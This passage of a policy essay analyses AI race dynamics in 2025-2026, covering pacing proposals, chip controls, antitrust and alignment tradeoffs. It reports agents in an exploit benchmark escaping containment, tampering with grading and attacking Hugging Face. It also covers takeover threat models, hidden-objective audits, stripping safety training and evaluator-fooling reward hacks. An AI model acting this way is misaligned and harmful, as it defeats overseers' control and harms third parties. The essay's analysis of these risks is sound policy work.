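The main objection to Katzke and Futerman's argument is that a trust dilemma arises only with certain payoffs. Roussel and colleagues find that racing may be the only stable outcome for two nearly equal states if each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. Better inspections would not help there, because a state would race even if it were sure that its rival had stopped. Katzke and Futerman also admit in a footnote that inspections could become harder if developers learn to spread training over many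 sites or need much less computing power.

Even in a real trust dilemma, an attack could lead a state to race by destroying its trust in its rival. A state that thought its rival was 50% likely to hold back would also hold back, under both sets of payoffs. If an attack cut that estimate to 10%, the state would race under both.

### Espionage, chips and talks in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, which it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. AI carried out much of the work. The campaign resembles the rival's attack that starts the argument, but the attackers used Anthropic's own model, Claude. A developer whose model has been used for spying has more reason to guard that model against misuse than to rush out a stronger one.

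Americans were also talking about a race before the disclosure. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI first, and in July 2025 the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan.

The distillation dispute of 2026 began with an accusation that a Chinese company had copied American advances. The administration's threatened sanctions and Anthropic's measures against copying would slow the rival without leading anyone to shorten safety tests. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, copying is dangerous even if nobody retaliates, because it narrows the lead that allows the front runner to be careful.

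Neither GTG-1002 nor the distillation dispute can be shown to have shortened safety work. Showing this would require a developer's testing plans from before and after the event and some evidence of why they changed, and outsiders rarely see such plans.

Safety work has also suffered without any attack. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems and reportedly never received the 20% of computing power it was promised. Rendall and colleagues describe cuts to the US federal workforce in early 2025 that affected employees working on AI, including AI safety. In 2026 concern about competitors led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause development. These other pressures would make the effect of an attack on safety work hard to detect.

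There is better evidence that people use a rival's progress as an argument against regulation. Rendall and colleagues note that critics of AI rules, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground. OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against restrictions on training AI with copyrighted material. These examples show that fear of a rival affects policy, but not that it leads developers to cut safety tests.

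It isn't even clear that China is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Rendall and colleagues cite, concludes that people and groups linked to the United States created almost all of the narrative that China is racing to superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Alibaba as evidence that China is racing. The Chinese company's chief executive announced a plan in 2025 to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. But one company's plans do not show what the Chinese government intends.

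Export controls on advanced chips are another response to a rival's progress. They can extend the leader's advantage, giving it more time for safety work. Critics argue that they also push China to make its own chips, which would shorten the lead later, and they may increase hostility. The formula for the leader's safety level, Δ/e, combines these effects by dividing the lead by the level of enmity. For example, if the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5 (invented numbers), the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%.

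| Effect of chip controls | Lead | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.3 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Longer lead, same enmity | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Longer lead, more enmity | 0.4 | 0.8 | 50% |
| China catches up, enmity remains | 0.3 | 0.8 | 63% |

The controls halve the danger if they only lengthen the lead, but raise it if they also make the rivals more hostile. If Chinese chipmakers later catch up, the lead disappears and the hostility remains. Chinese developers were only months behind in 2026 despite the controls, though they might have been even closer without them.

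Washington has repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues read this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing. The loosening could also be part of a strategy to keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers, so it is only weak evidence about motives.

In September 2026 the United States and China instead agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Talks might lower enmity, but they might also teach each side more about the other's capabilities, which raises the risk in the model. With two teams, full enmity and no information, the chance of disaster is 50%. If talks revealed everything and lowered enmity only to 0.8, the chance would rise to 59%. Enmity would have to fall further for talks to reduce the risk. At 0.5, for example, the chance would be 42%.

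However, AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI already publish estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. If each side already knows roughly where the other stands, the risk starts at 67%, and even the smaller fall in enmity would reduce it. Joint safety research might be an easier subject for the talks than limits on development, which would need inspections. Rendall and colleagues think such research could succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail, and it would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it.

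## Slowing development, and who gains from it

Developers can also ease a race by slowing down, which gives safety work time to catch up and makes misalignment and accidents less likely. But if only careful developers slow down, a careless one may take the lead. Chips and research ideas may accumulate during a pause and make progress jump when it ends. And companies that agree to slow down together may become a cartel, a group of competitors that limit production to earn more.

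### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran its models through ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well AI can exploit software flaws. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents (copies of a model that act on their own) took part, roughly 95% of them running an unreleased research model. They broke out of their closed test environment, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and tried to tamper with their grading system. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, and one ran code on another company's systems, according to Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026).

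Whether slowing down is a good response depends on what went wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, treated the attack as misalignment because the agents went after targets unrelated to their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he reached this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the models' usual safeguards for the test.

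The Italian newspaper's other article treats the event as closer to an accident and recommends certified containment for tests, minimal permissions for agents, rapid reporting of incidents and full civil liability for negligent releases. These remedies would have few of the side effects of a slowdown, since no developer would lose its lead and competitors wouldn't have to agree on anything. They seem worth adopting in any case. Better containment would have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have explained why hundreds of them joined an attack that nobody had asked for, and finding that out takes time.

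### What Amodei means by pacing

Amodei's other reason for slowing down is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. In its full form, a model would build the next one without human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Progress doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to code, but Amodei thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement.

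Amodei's September essay, which links to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, asks developers to slow down without halting training. It proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace*.

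Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of the time. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so he expects an extra year or two of work on them to greatly reduce the risk. He would use the time for better testing and research into what happens inside a model, among other things, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

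In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes that AI can be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei never explains the last belief, and wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. Amodei's answer would show how much of his objection is about rivals, since a universal pause would remove that concern.

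The sequel sets out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail. Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before general release. A government body or an authorised third party would test and audit the models. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The authorities could stop the training or release of any model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities.

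### When a careful developer slows alone

When one developer slows down, the total risk can rise even if that developer's own system becomes safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company has a 70% chance of building a very powerful AI first and a careless rival has a 30% chance. The careful company's system would carry a 4% risk of catastrophe and the rival's 8%, so the total risk is 5.2%.

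The careful company now slows down, which cuts the risk from its own system to 3% but also cuts its chance of being first to 50%. The total risk rises to 5.5%. Slowing down would have lowered the total risk if the company had kept more than a 56% chance of being first. If a law slowed both companies, cut both risks by a quarter and left each company's chance of being first unchanged, the total risk would fall to 3.9%.

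Anthropic changed its rules with competitors in mind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links stronger models to stronger safeguards, used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

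This makes sense in the example, because a company can slow down and still expect to be first only with a long lead. But if every developer adopted the same rule, nobody would pause in a close race, so the rule would fail when developers are most tempted to cut precautions.

Nine months later Anthropic did slow down, moving the start of pretraining for its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. According to Mynavi News, the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that no safety incident triggered the delay, and that Anthropic has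 also paused new frontier releases until it is better at detecting misuse.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over another American developer, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers. The shortest extension that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk was an extra year, about nine times as long. A single company could perhaps delay for a few weeks without giving up too much of its lead, so a year's delay would require the others to slow down too.

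A wider slowdown also has to be verifiable. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, it said the leading developers would have to take part and would need a credible way to show they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The later six-week delay counts somewhat against that view, though it was a much smaller sacrifice than a pause would be.

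Amodei would hold talks with China and also tighten export controls on chips. In July 2026, three bills that would tighten these controls, the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, were headed for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to a report posted by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026). thezvi supports all three and thinks the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. But any hostility the controls caused would make it harder to negotiate a slowdown by both countries.

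### What rivals released during the pauses

The summer of 2026 was a small test of the fear that rivals will overtake a developer that slows down. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to its *Path to Astra*, the pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and stopped using some riskier training environments for several weeks.

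Rivals kept releasing models, but none took the lead. In August, Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer, Elon Musk's AI company released Grok 4.6, and DeepSeek released an experimental version of V4 Flash. On 7 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on the general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Both models had come out that month, from companies that had paused.

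This is weak evidence that pausing is safe, because the pauses were short and partial, and most of the work on the September models was probably done before they began. The effects of losing a month of training would show up in the next generation of models.

OpenAI shelved a planned October release, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models from mid-October to 18 November and says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, shortly before it announced its delay, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

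Google may therefore have gained in coding while OpenAI held back. It might have done so anyway, and one index is weak evidence of overall strength. It is also unclear whether this would be a bad result, because the side effect occurs only if the new leader is less careful than the old one, and Google's position is not evidence either way. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, endorsed a version of the pacing proposal within hours.

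### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused resources for AI progress that builds up while something holds development back. During a pause in training, chipmakers keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, developers can use all of these at once, so progress may jump. Safety researchers may then face a far stronger system without having studied the ones in between.

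How much this matters depends on how much accumulates. Suppose that AI rises one level a year, reaches level 1 in year 1 and becomes dangerous at level 3. A one-year pause begins in year 1:

| | Jump when the pause ends | Danger begins |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | None | Year 3 |
| Pause, nothing accumulates | None | Year 4 |
| Pause, half of normal progress accumulates | Half a level | Middle of year 3 |
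| Pause, all of normal progress accumulates | One level | Year 3 |

Even in the last row, the pause does not make the danger arrive sooner. Researchers get an extra year with the level 1 system but lose the year in which they would have watched it grow to level 2. Amodei thinks researchers learn more from stronger models, so by his argument a pause with a full overhang could be worse than no pause.

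A pause could also make the race closer. If the leader stops while others catch up, everyone starts level when the pause ends, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions.

The overhang would probably not be complete. A company that pauses for a year has a bigger stock of chips afterwards, but it has lost a year of computing on the old ones. Engineers also learn how to run very large training jobs by running slightly smaller ones, so a company that skipped a size would probably hit faults that took months to fix.

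A long pause should also reduce spending on chips, since investors pay for data centres in the hope of selling better models. AI-related shares fell around the world on the Monday after the September essay, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). But Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for about a week, rose 5% on the day of the November essay, so investors don't seem to regard every delay as a loss.

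Research methods are the more worrying part of the stock, because they cost much less than chips and AI can now help to find them. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes a test in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. If models are as good at finding ways to make AI more capable, ideas will accumulate quickly during a pause, especially as Anthropic is continuing small-scale research during its own pause. But the test was on a safety problem, so the result also suggests that a pause would now be more productive for safety work than before.

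A limit on speed creates less of an overhang than a stop, because developers keep using what they have. Amodei's waiting period is a limit of this kind. Suppose AI doubles the pace of development with each generation, so that successive models take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on. Without a limit, the endless series would fit into two years. If each new model had to wait 90 days before helping build its successor, there could be at most about four such generations a year, however fast the systems worked. A 60-day wait would allow six.

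Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would allow 26 generations of models a year and so does little to limit a runaway process, though it gives staff time to examine each model. Exempting safety and security research is sensible, but some of that research also makes models more capable. The proposed law would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones, so a developer might avoid it with a series of small improvements unless the authorities added them up.

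### The cartel charge

The companies that would slow down are competitors, and several of them would profit from doing so. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $2 billion a month until a better one replaces it. If it is replaced after six months, it makes a $2 billion profit. If every developer agrees to hold back its next model for three more months, the profit rises to $8 billion. The companies would quadruple their profits without discussing prices, and customers would wait three more months for a better model.

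Agreements among companies to delay releases usually break down, because each member can gain by releasing early while the others wait. Pacing would solve this problem, since evaluators inside every company would notice cheating and a law would punish it. The measures that make a safety agreement credible would therefore also make a cartel stable, and critics can raise this concern without showing that anybody is lying about the danger.

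Il Foglio makes a related argument about the evaluators. Anthropic accepted them voluntarily and asked governments to impose them on everyone else, and a burden a company already bears becomes an advantage once its rivals must bear it too. The article cites the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they profited from selling it illegally. The article says Anthropic plays both roles.

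Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the cost of complying would strangle new companies.

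It is hard to infer the companies' motives from any of this. A sincere advocate of safety would want the rules to bind everyone, because slowing down alone gives a rival the lead, and a would-be monopolist would ask for much the same thing. Il Foglio's first article is more useful because it separates what Anthropic promised to do itself from what it asked governments to impose. Admitting evaluators is some evidence of good faith, because the company has to spend money and give up some confidentiality, whereas asking the state to limit competitors requires very little sacrifice. The details of the proposals are a better guide to their effects than the companies' motives are.

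### Private agreements and the antitrust exemption

The cartel charge is most convincing when the companies make the agreement among themselves. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, may forbid. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects some joint research, would cover such agreements only in part.

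Within days of the September essay, four consumers filed a lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had agreed to slow AI. Their case rests on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Companies can publicly agree with a competitor without making an agreement, so the case may be hard to win, but the threat of similar suits could discourage companies from discussing safety at all.

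Members of Congress had proposed exemptions before the essay appeared. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted an amendment to the 2027 defence bill. Its heading in the official record on GovInfo, "Collaboration on adversarial threats and AI security risks", suggests joint defence against attackers more than a joint limit on the pace of development. The Senate left the amendment available for a vote but did not adopt it. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the bill.

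A House amendment, Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, goes further and would exempt two kinds of cooperation by companies or other bodies outside the federal government. The first is sharing information about AI security risks in good faith and for that purpose alone. This would be hard to turn into a cartel, because knowing about a rival's security flaw does not raise prices. The second is exchanging information or assistance solely to coordinate strategies that reduce the risks "via delaying", which is much closer to a joint slowdown.

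The second exemption depends heavily on the words "exclusive purpose". In the example above, a three-month delay gives researchers more time and each company another $6 billion, and an outsider could not tell from the delay which the companies wanted. A court would have to infer their purpose from emails and meeting minutes. Requiring an agency to approve each delay in advance, publish its reasons and set an end date would make abuse harder, but the government would then be setting the pace of development.

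H.R. 9914, a separate House bill on antitrust law and sharing information about frontier-model risks, went to the Judiciary Committee in July, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 9914 (119th) Legislative Design*. By the autumn, lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies were asking whether any antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

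### Rules that bind every frontier developer

Defenders of pacing can reply that under a law, unlike a cartel, officials rather than competitors would decide when to delay a model. Companies could not quietly extend the arrangement to prices, and a developer that disagreed could go to court. However, Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" is about laws, so a rule passed by a legislature can still serve the companies that profit from it.

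The Senate has been negotiating a bill of its own since at least September. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* and Reuters describe the draft, which differs from Amodei's principles in several ways:

| | Amodei's principles, November | Senate draft, September |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those at or near the frontier | Those with the most advanced models |
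| Who tests | A government body or an authorised third party | Government auditors could test products |
| Who can stop a model | The authorities, during training, internal use or release | The government, at release, subject to challenge in federal court |
| State safety laws | States could be stricter in most areas | Blocked for certain risks |
| Liability | Existing liability stays | A new "duty of care" to prevent catastrophic risks |

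Both proposals exempt small developers. An earlier plan, in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have set a threshold of computing power above which a third party would test models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Such a threshold weakens the claim that the rules would stifle start-ups, since a firm with a $20 million model would probably pay nothing. It could still hurt a company that had grown enough to challenge the leaders, because its compliance costs would begin at about that point. A fixed threshold would also cover more companies as computing power became cheaper.

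The cartel charge doesn't fit the waiting period well, because the wait restricts the strongest developers most and gives companies below the threshold time to catch up. A 90-day wait could close between two-fifths and three-quarters of the four-to-seven-month lag in hacking ability that AISI measured for open-weight models. But this also brings back the first side effect, since many of the developers catching up would be Chinese, outside the reach of an American law and perhaps less careful. Exempting more challengers therefore makes a law less like a cartel but worse at keeping careful developers ahead.

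State laws and liability also weaken the simplest version of the charge. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they followed the AI rules. Established companies would be the most likely defendants. The provision that helps them most is the Senate draft's block on some state laws, which would spare them from following many sets of rules.

How evaluators are chosen and paid is a weaker point. The American Conservative says Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture receives about $200 million a year from the company it is supposed to check, and has a financial reason to keep the contract. The magazine also says METR, the non-profit that investigated the July attack, gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works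 at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The family tie is a reason to want other evaluators as well, but it doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong.

If a public body authorised the evaluators, as the November principles would require for tests and audits, a company could choose only from an approved list, though it might still pick the most lenient firm on it. Amodei's earlier plan allowed for private organisations that the government would authorise and inspect. Mynavi News' account of the five principles does not specify who would pay. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In the United States, national banks pay fees to a federal regulator, which chooses the examiners. Copying that arrangement would remove most of the conflict of interest.

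Another problem is that developers, according to thezvi, are not giving evaluators everything an employee would see, because they have trade secrets to protect. He also expects companies to meet a requirement for risk reports without revealing much. Anthropic already wrote a safety document for a California law while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Stronger rules would give officials more power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the regulators who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker. The complaint is unfair to Amodei's earlier plan, which would let officials block models only over the four dangers and asks for protection against political favouritism. Such limits would matter more under the November version, which would let the authorities intervene in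 training and internal use as well as release. The Senate draft includes one safeguard, a right to challenge decisions in federal court, but a company could lose its lead while waiting for a ruling.

None of this was close to becoming law in the autumn of 2026. President Trump said in September that existing powers were enough, which suggested he would not sign new rules. In October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for catastrophic risks. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says they could pass a bill but the White House might not welcome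 it.

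## Safer systems, obedient systems and greater risk-taking

A developer that slows down gains time for alignment research. Successful research would lower the risk of misalignment but could raise other risks. A system that reliably carries out its operators' wishes will also carry out harmful ones, which makes misuse easier. Developers who trust their safeguards may also build or release more powerful systems than they otherwise would, which is a form of risk compensation.

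### Whose wishes an aligned system follows

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the first problem the AGI alignment dilemma. They assume that somebody builds an AGI strong enough to overpower humanity. If it is misaligned, they expect it to seek power, because money, computers and control over people help with almost any goal (AI researchers call this "instrumental convergence"). Humanity could then lose control of its future. If the AGI is aligned, the people it is aligned with could use it to subjugate everyone else. They could hardly do this with a misaligned system, because it would not reliably follow a long plan.

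Some philosophers doubt that a misaligned AGI would try to take over. It might reach its goal more easily by specialized means, or act on learned habits instead of pursuing one goal relentlessly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a vastly superior system would lose little by taking over, and that any system able to plan would notice that power is useful. They concede that the danger varies, since a system told to arrange a pleasant evening has less use for unlimited resources than one told to maximize pleasure.

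They also concede that alignment doesn't necessarily increase misuse. An AGI aligned with one general would serve that general, but one aligned with everybody who could be harmed would consider all their interests. A system could also be aligned enough not to seize power but too unreliable to help people carry out an elaborate plot. A partly aligned system, however, might pose both risks, being reliable enough to misuse and still liable to seize power.

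Making an AI system's goals follow its owner's changes of mind raises the risk of misuse, but keeping its goals fixed raises the risk of misalignment. Suppose a president has an AGI built to protect free elections, then loses interest in free elections. A system that adopts each new wish would help rig the next vote if asked. One that keeps its original goal would refuse, but it would also keep a badly chosen goal after everyone had noticed the mistake.

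### What current techniques do to the risk of misuse

Whether the tradeoff exists in practice depends on the methods that developers use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assess two families of alignment techniques in detail and identify two other kinds of safety research that might avoid the problem:

| Technique | How it works | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | People, or another AI, rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer | Makes models more useful to everyone, including attackers; a developer can reward harmful answers in the same way |
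| Representation engineering | Researchers find the internal pattern that corresponds to, say, honesty, and strengthen it | The same method can make a model dishonest or more willing to seek power |
| Robustness research | Researchers make a model behave consistently when it meets unusual or hostile inputs | Probably lowers it, since attackers find the model harder to manipulate |
| AI control | Developers monitor and restrict a model that they assume may be working against them | Probably adds little, since the model need not become more obedient |

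Feedback training usually aims to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to a poisoner, and only training for harmlessness counters this. OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-4 mainly for helpfulness, before a second round of training against harm. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) reports that a tester posing as an anti-AI radical got the early version to suggest assassinating AI leaders by name. OpenAI never planned to release that version, but the example shows how much a model's safety depends on the last stage of training.

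Safety training is also easy to undo. Anyone who can chat with a model can try to trick it, but retraining it takes more access, and editing its internal patterns takes the weights. Guest and colleagues estimate that someone with the weights can largely remove a language model's safety training with hundreds of dollars and an ordinary computer. Thieves and users of open-weight models, as well as the companies that invented feedback methods, can therefore use them.

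Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential techniques, to the extent that they work, probably raise the chance of catastrophic misuse. They call this conclusion speculative. There is good evidence that attackers get past safeguards and that retraining removes them. The evidence that alignment research has made a catastrophe more likely is much weaker, because today's models cannot do what the argument assumes an AGI could.

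The tradeoff is different if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer intends, as Guest and colleagues define it. A company that doesn't want customers to make nerve gas can then reduce misuse by aligning its model better, because the model will refuse such requests more reliably. Alignment increases misuse only when the developer itself wants to do harm or someone else takes the developer's place, which Guest and colleagues call the "bad principal problem".

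### The alignment trap

Some writers draw a bleaker conclusion, which they call the alignment trap. They share the worry that obedient AI would free dictators from depending on human helpers. They add that controllable AI is easier to sell, so it attracts investment and brings more powerful systems sooner. They suggest that safety researchers should perhaps keep their methods private, since whoever is most determined to seize power will use them too.

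But the public would also lose power if nobody could control a very powerful AI, because a misaligned system that took over would take power from everyone, including the would-be dictator. The comparison between these two ways of losing power depends on how likely each is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misaligned AGI has a 50% chance of taking over and an aligned one has a 20% chance of producing a human tyranny. Research that raises the chance of alignment from 40% to 60% cuts the risk of AI takeover from 30% to 20% and raises the risk of tyranny from 8% to 12%, so the total risk falls from 38% to 32%. The research does harm overall only if a human tyranny would be more than two and a half times as bad as an AI takeover. Few people who expect an AI takeover to kill everybody would consider tyranny that much worse, although a tyrant who kept people alive to torment them might be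 worse than extinction.

The kind of research also matters. An experiment that demonstrates how AI can deceive its makers gives a would-be dictator little help and might even deter him. A method for making AI follow orders exactly would help him most, and could lead him to go ahead if fear of losing control was holding him back. Keeping such a method secret would also have a drawback, because other researchers could not check the work or improve it. For this reason, Guest and colleagues think that sharing some findings only with people who build safeguards will often be the wrong choice.

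### Refusals, laws and audits

A developer can try to make a system that obeys its owner in most things but not everything. The simplest way is to train the system to refuse some requests, which stops many ordinary users but gives less protection against the owner.

Refusals also conflict with another safety goal. Many researchers want AI to be "corrigible", meaning that people can correct its goals or switch it off. A corrigible system accepts correction from whoever controls it, so a thief or a usurper could redirect it. An AGI built to resist misuse might be very good at it, but it would also resist engineers trying to fix a fault in its goals. Customers also push developers toward obedient systems, since few people will pay for an assistant that argues with them.

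A more ambitious idea is law-following AI, which the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in detail in 2025. Developers would build AI agents to refuse orders to break important laws, even when the orders came from their owners. An army's robots, for example, would decline to arrest members of parliament illegally. This would replace some of the protection that disobedient soldiers now give. It would work best against a ruler who has to break the law to gain power, since one who can first rewrite the law, or appoint the judges who interpret it, could stay within it. The system would also have to decide quickly whether an order is legal, a question on which lawyers often disagree.

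Neither safeguard helps if the owner has secretly trained the system to make exceptions, so outsiders need a way to find hidden loyalties. In a 2025 test, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

This suggests that audits can find hidden loyalties when auditors have deep access, but may fail without it. It was only one experiment, though, and a government might hide a loyalty more carefully. An audit also covers only the version the auditors saw, and the owner could retrain the model the following week. To catch such changes, auditors would have to monitor the training process continuously, including the people who run it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want safety evaluations to routinely cover misuse by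 designers and thieves as well as by customers.

### What drivers did with safer cars

A 1975 study of car safety by the economist Sam Peltzman made famous the claim that safety measures encourage people to take risks. It examined the equipment, such as seat belts, that the US government had required in new cars since the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment, but Peltzman found that the rules had not reduced deaths. He argued that some buyers would have chosen safer cars anyway, and that drivers took more risks when they felt protected. Part of his data suggested that fewer people died inside cars while more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased.

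Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. Robert Crandall and John Graham reported in 1984 that drivers did take more risks in safer cars, but that the safety equipment saved far more lives than were lost to the added risk-taking. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly.

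Antilock brakes did worse than seat belts. In a Munich taxi fleet in the 1980s, cabs with antilock brakes crashed about as often as cabs without them. The reason may be that a seat belt helps a driver only in a crash, while better brakes let the driver go faster and brake later on every trip. People seem more likely to respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks when it also improves performance.

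Alignment is more like better brakes than seat belts, because a model that does what its developer intends is more useful as well as less dangerous. Containment and emergency shutdown are more like seat belts. The comparison with cars may also understate how much risk developers would take, because a reckless driver is usually the first to get hurt, while an AI developer would share the harm from a catastrophe with everyone else.

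### A false sense of security and a dangerous valley

Developers may take more risk because they wrongly believe a system is safe. Guest and colleagues call this the "false sense of security" problem and describe three causes. A technique may make a system look aligned when it isn't. For example, researchers rewarded a robot hand for grasping an object, and it learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. A technique may also work on today's models but fail on stronger ones. Finally, a company may do showy safety work to protect its reputation.

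Guest and colleagues' most provocative example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically and sometimes threateningly when it appeared in 2023. Microsoft could apparently have prevented this with feedback training. They suggest that the world may have been better off without that training, because the episode did little harm and taught many people that alignment was a problem. A better-behaved chatbot would have looked safe without showing whether the same training would work on a much stronger system.

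A developer can also take too much risk with a perfectly accurate view of the danger. Suppose that releasing a model would bring the developer $10 billion and society as a whole $20 billion, including the developer's share. A disaster would cost society $500 billion, of which the developer would bear $50 billion. The developer gains from release if the chance of disaster is below 20%, but society gains only if it is below 4%. (These numbers are invented.)

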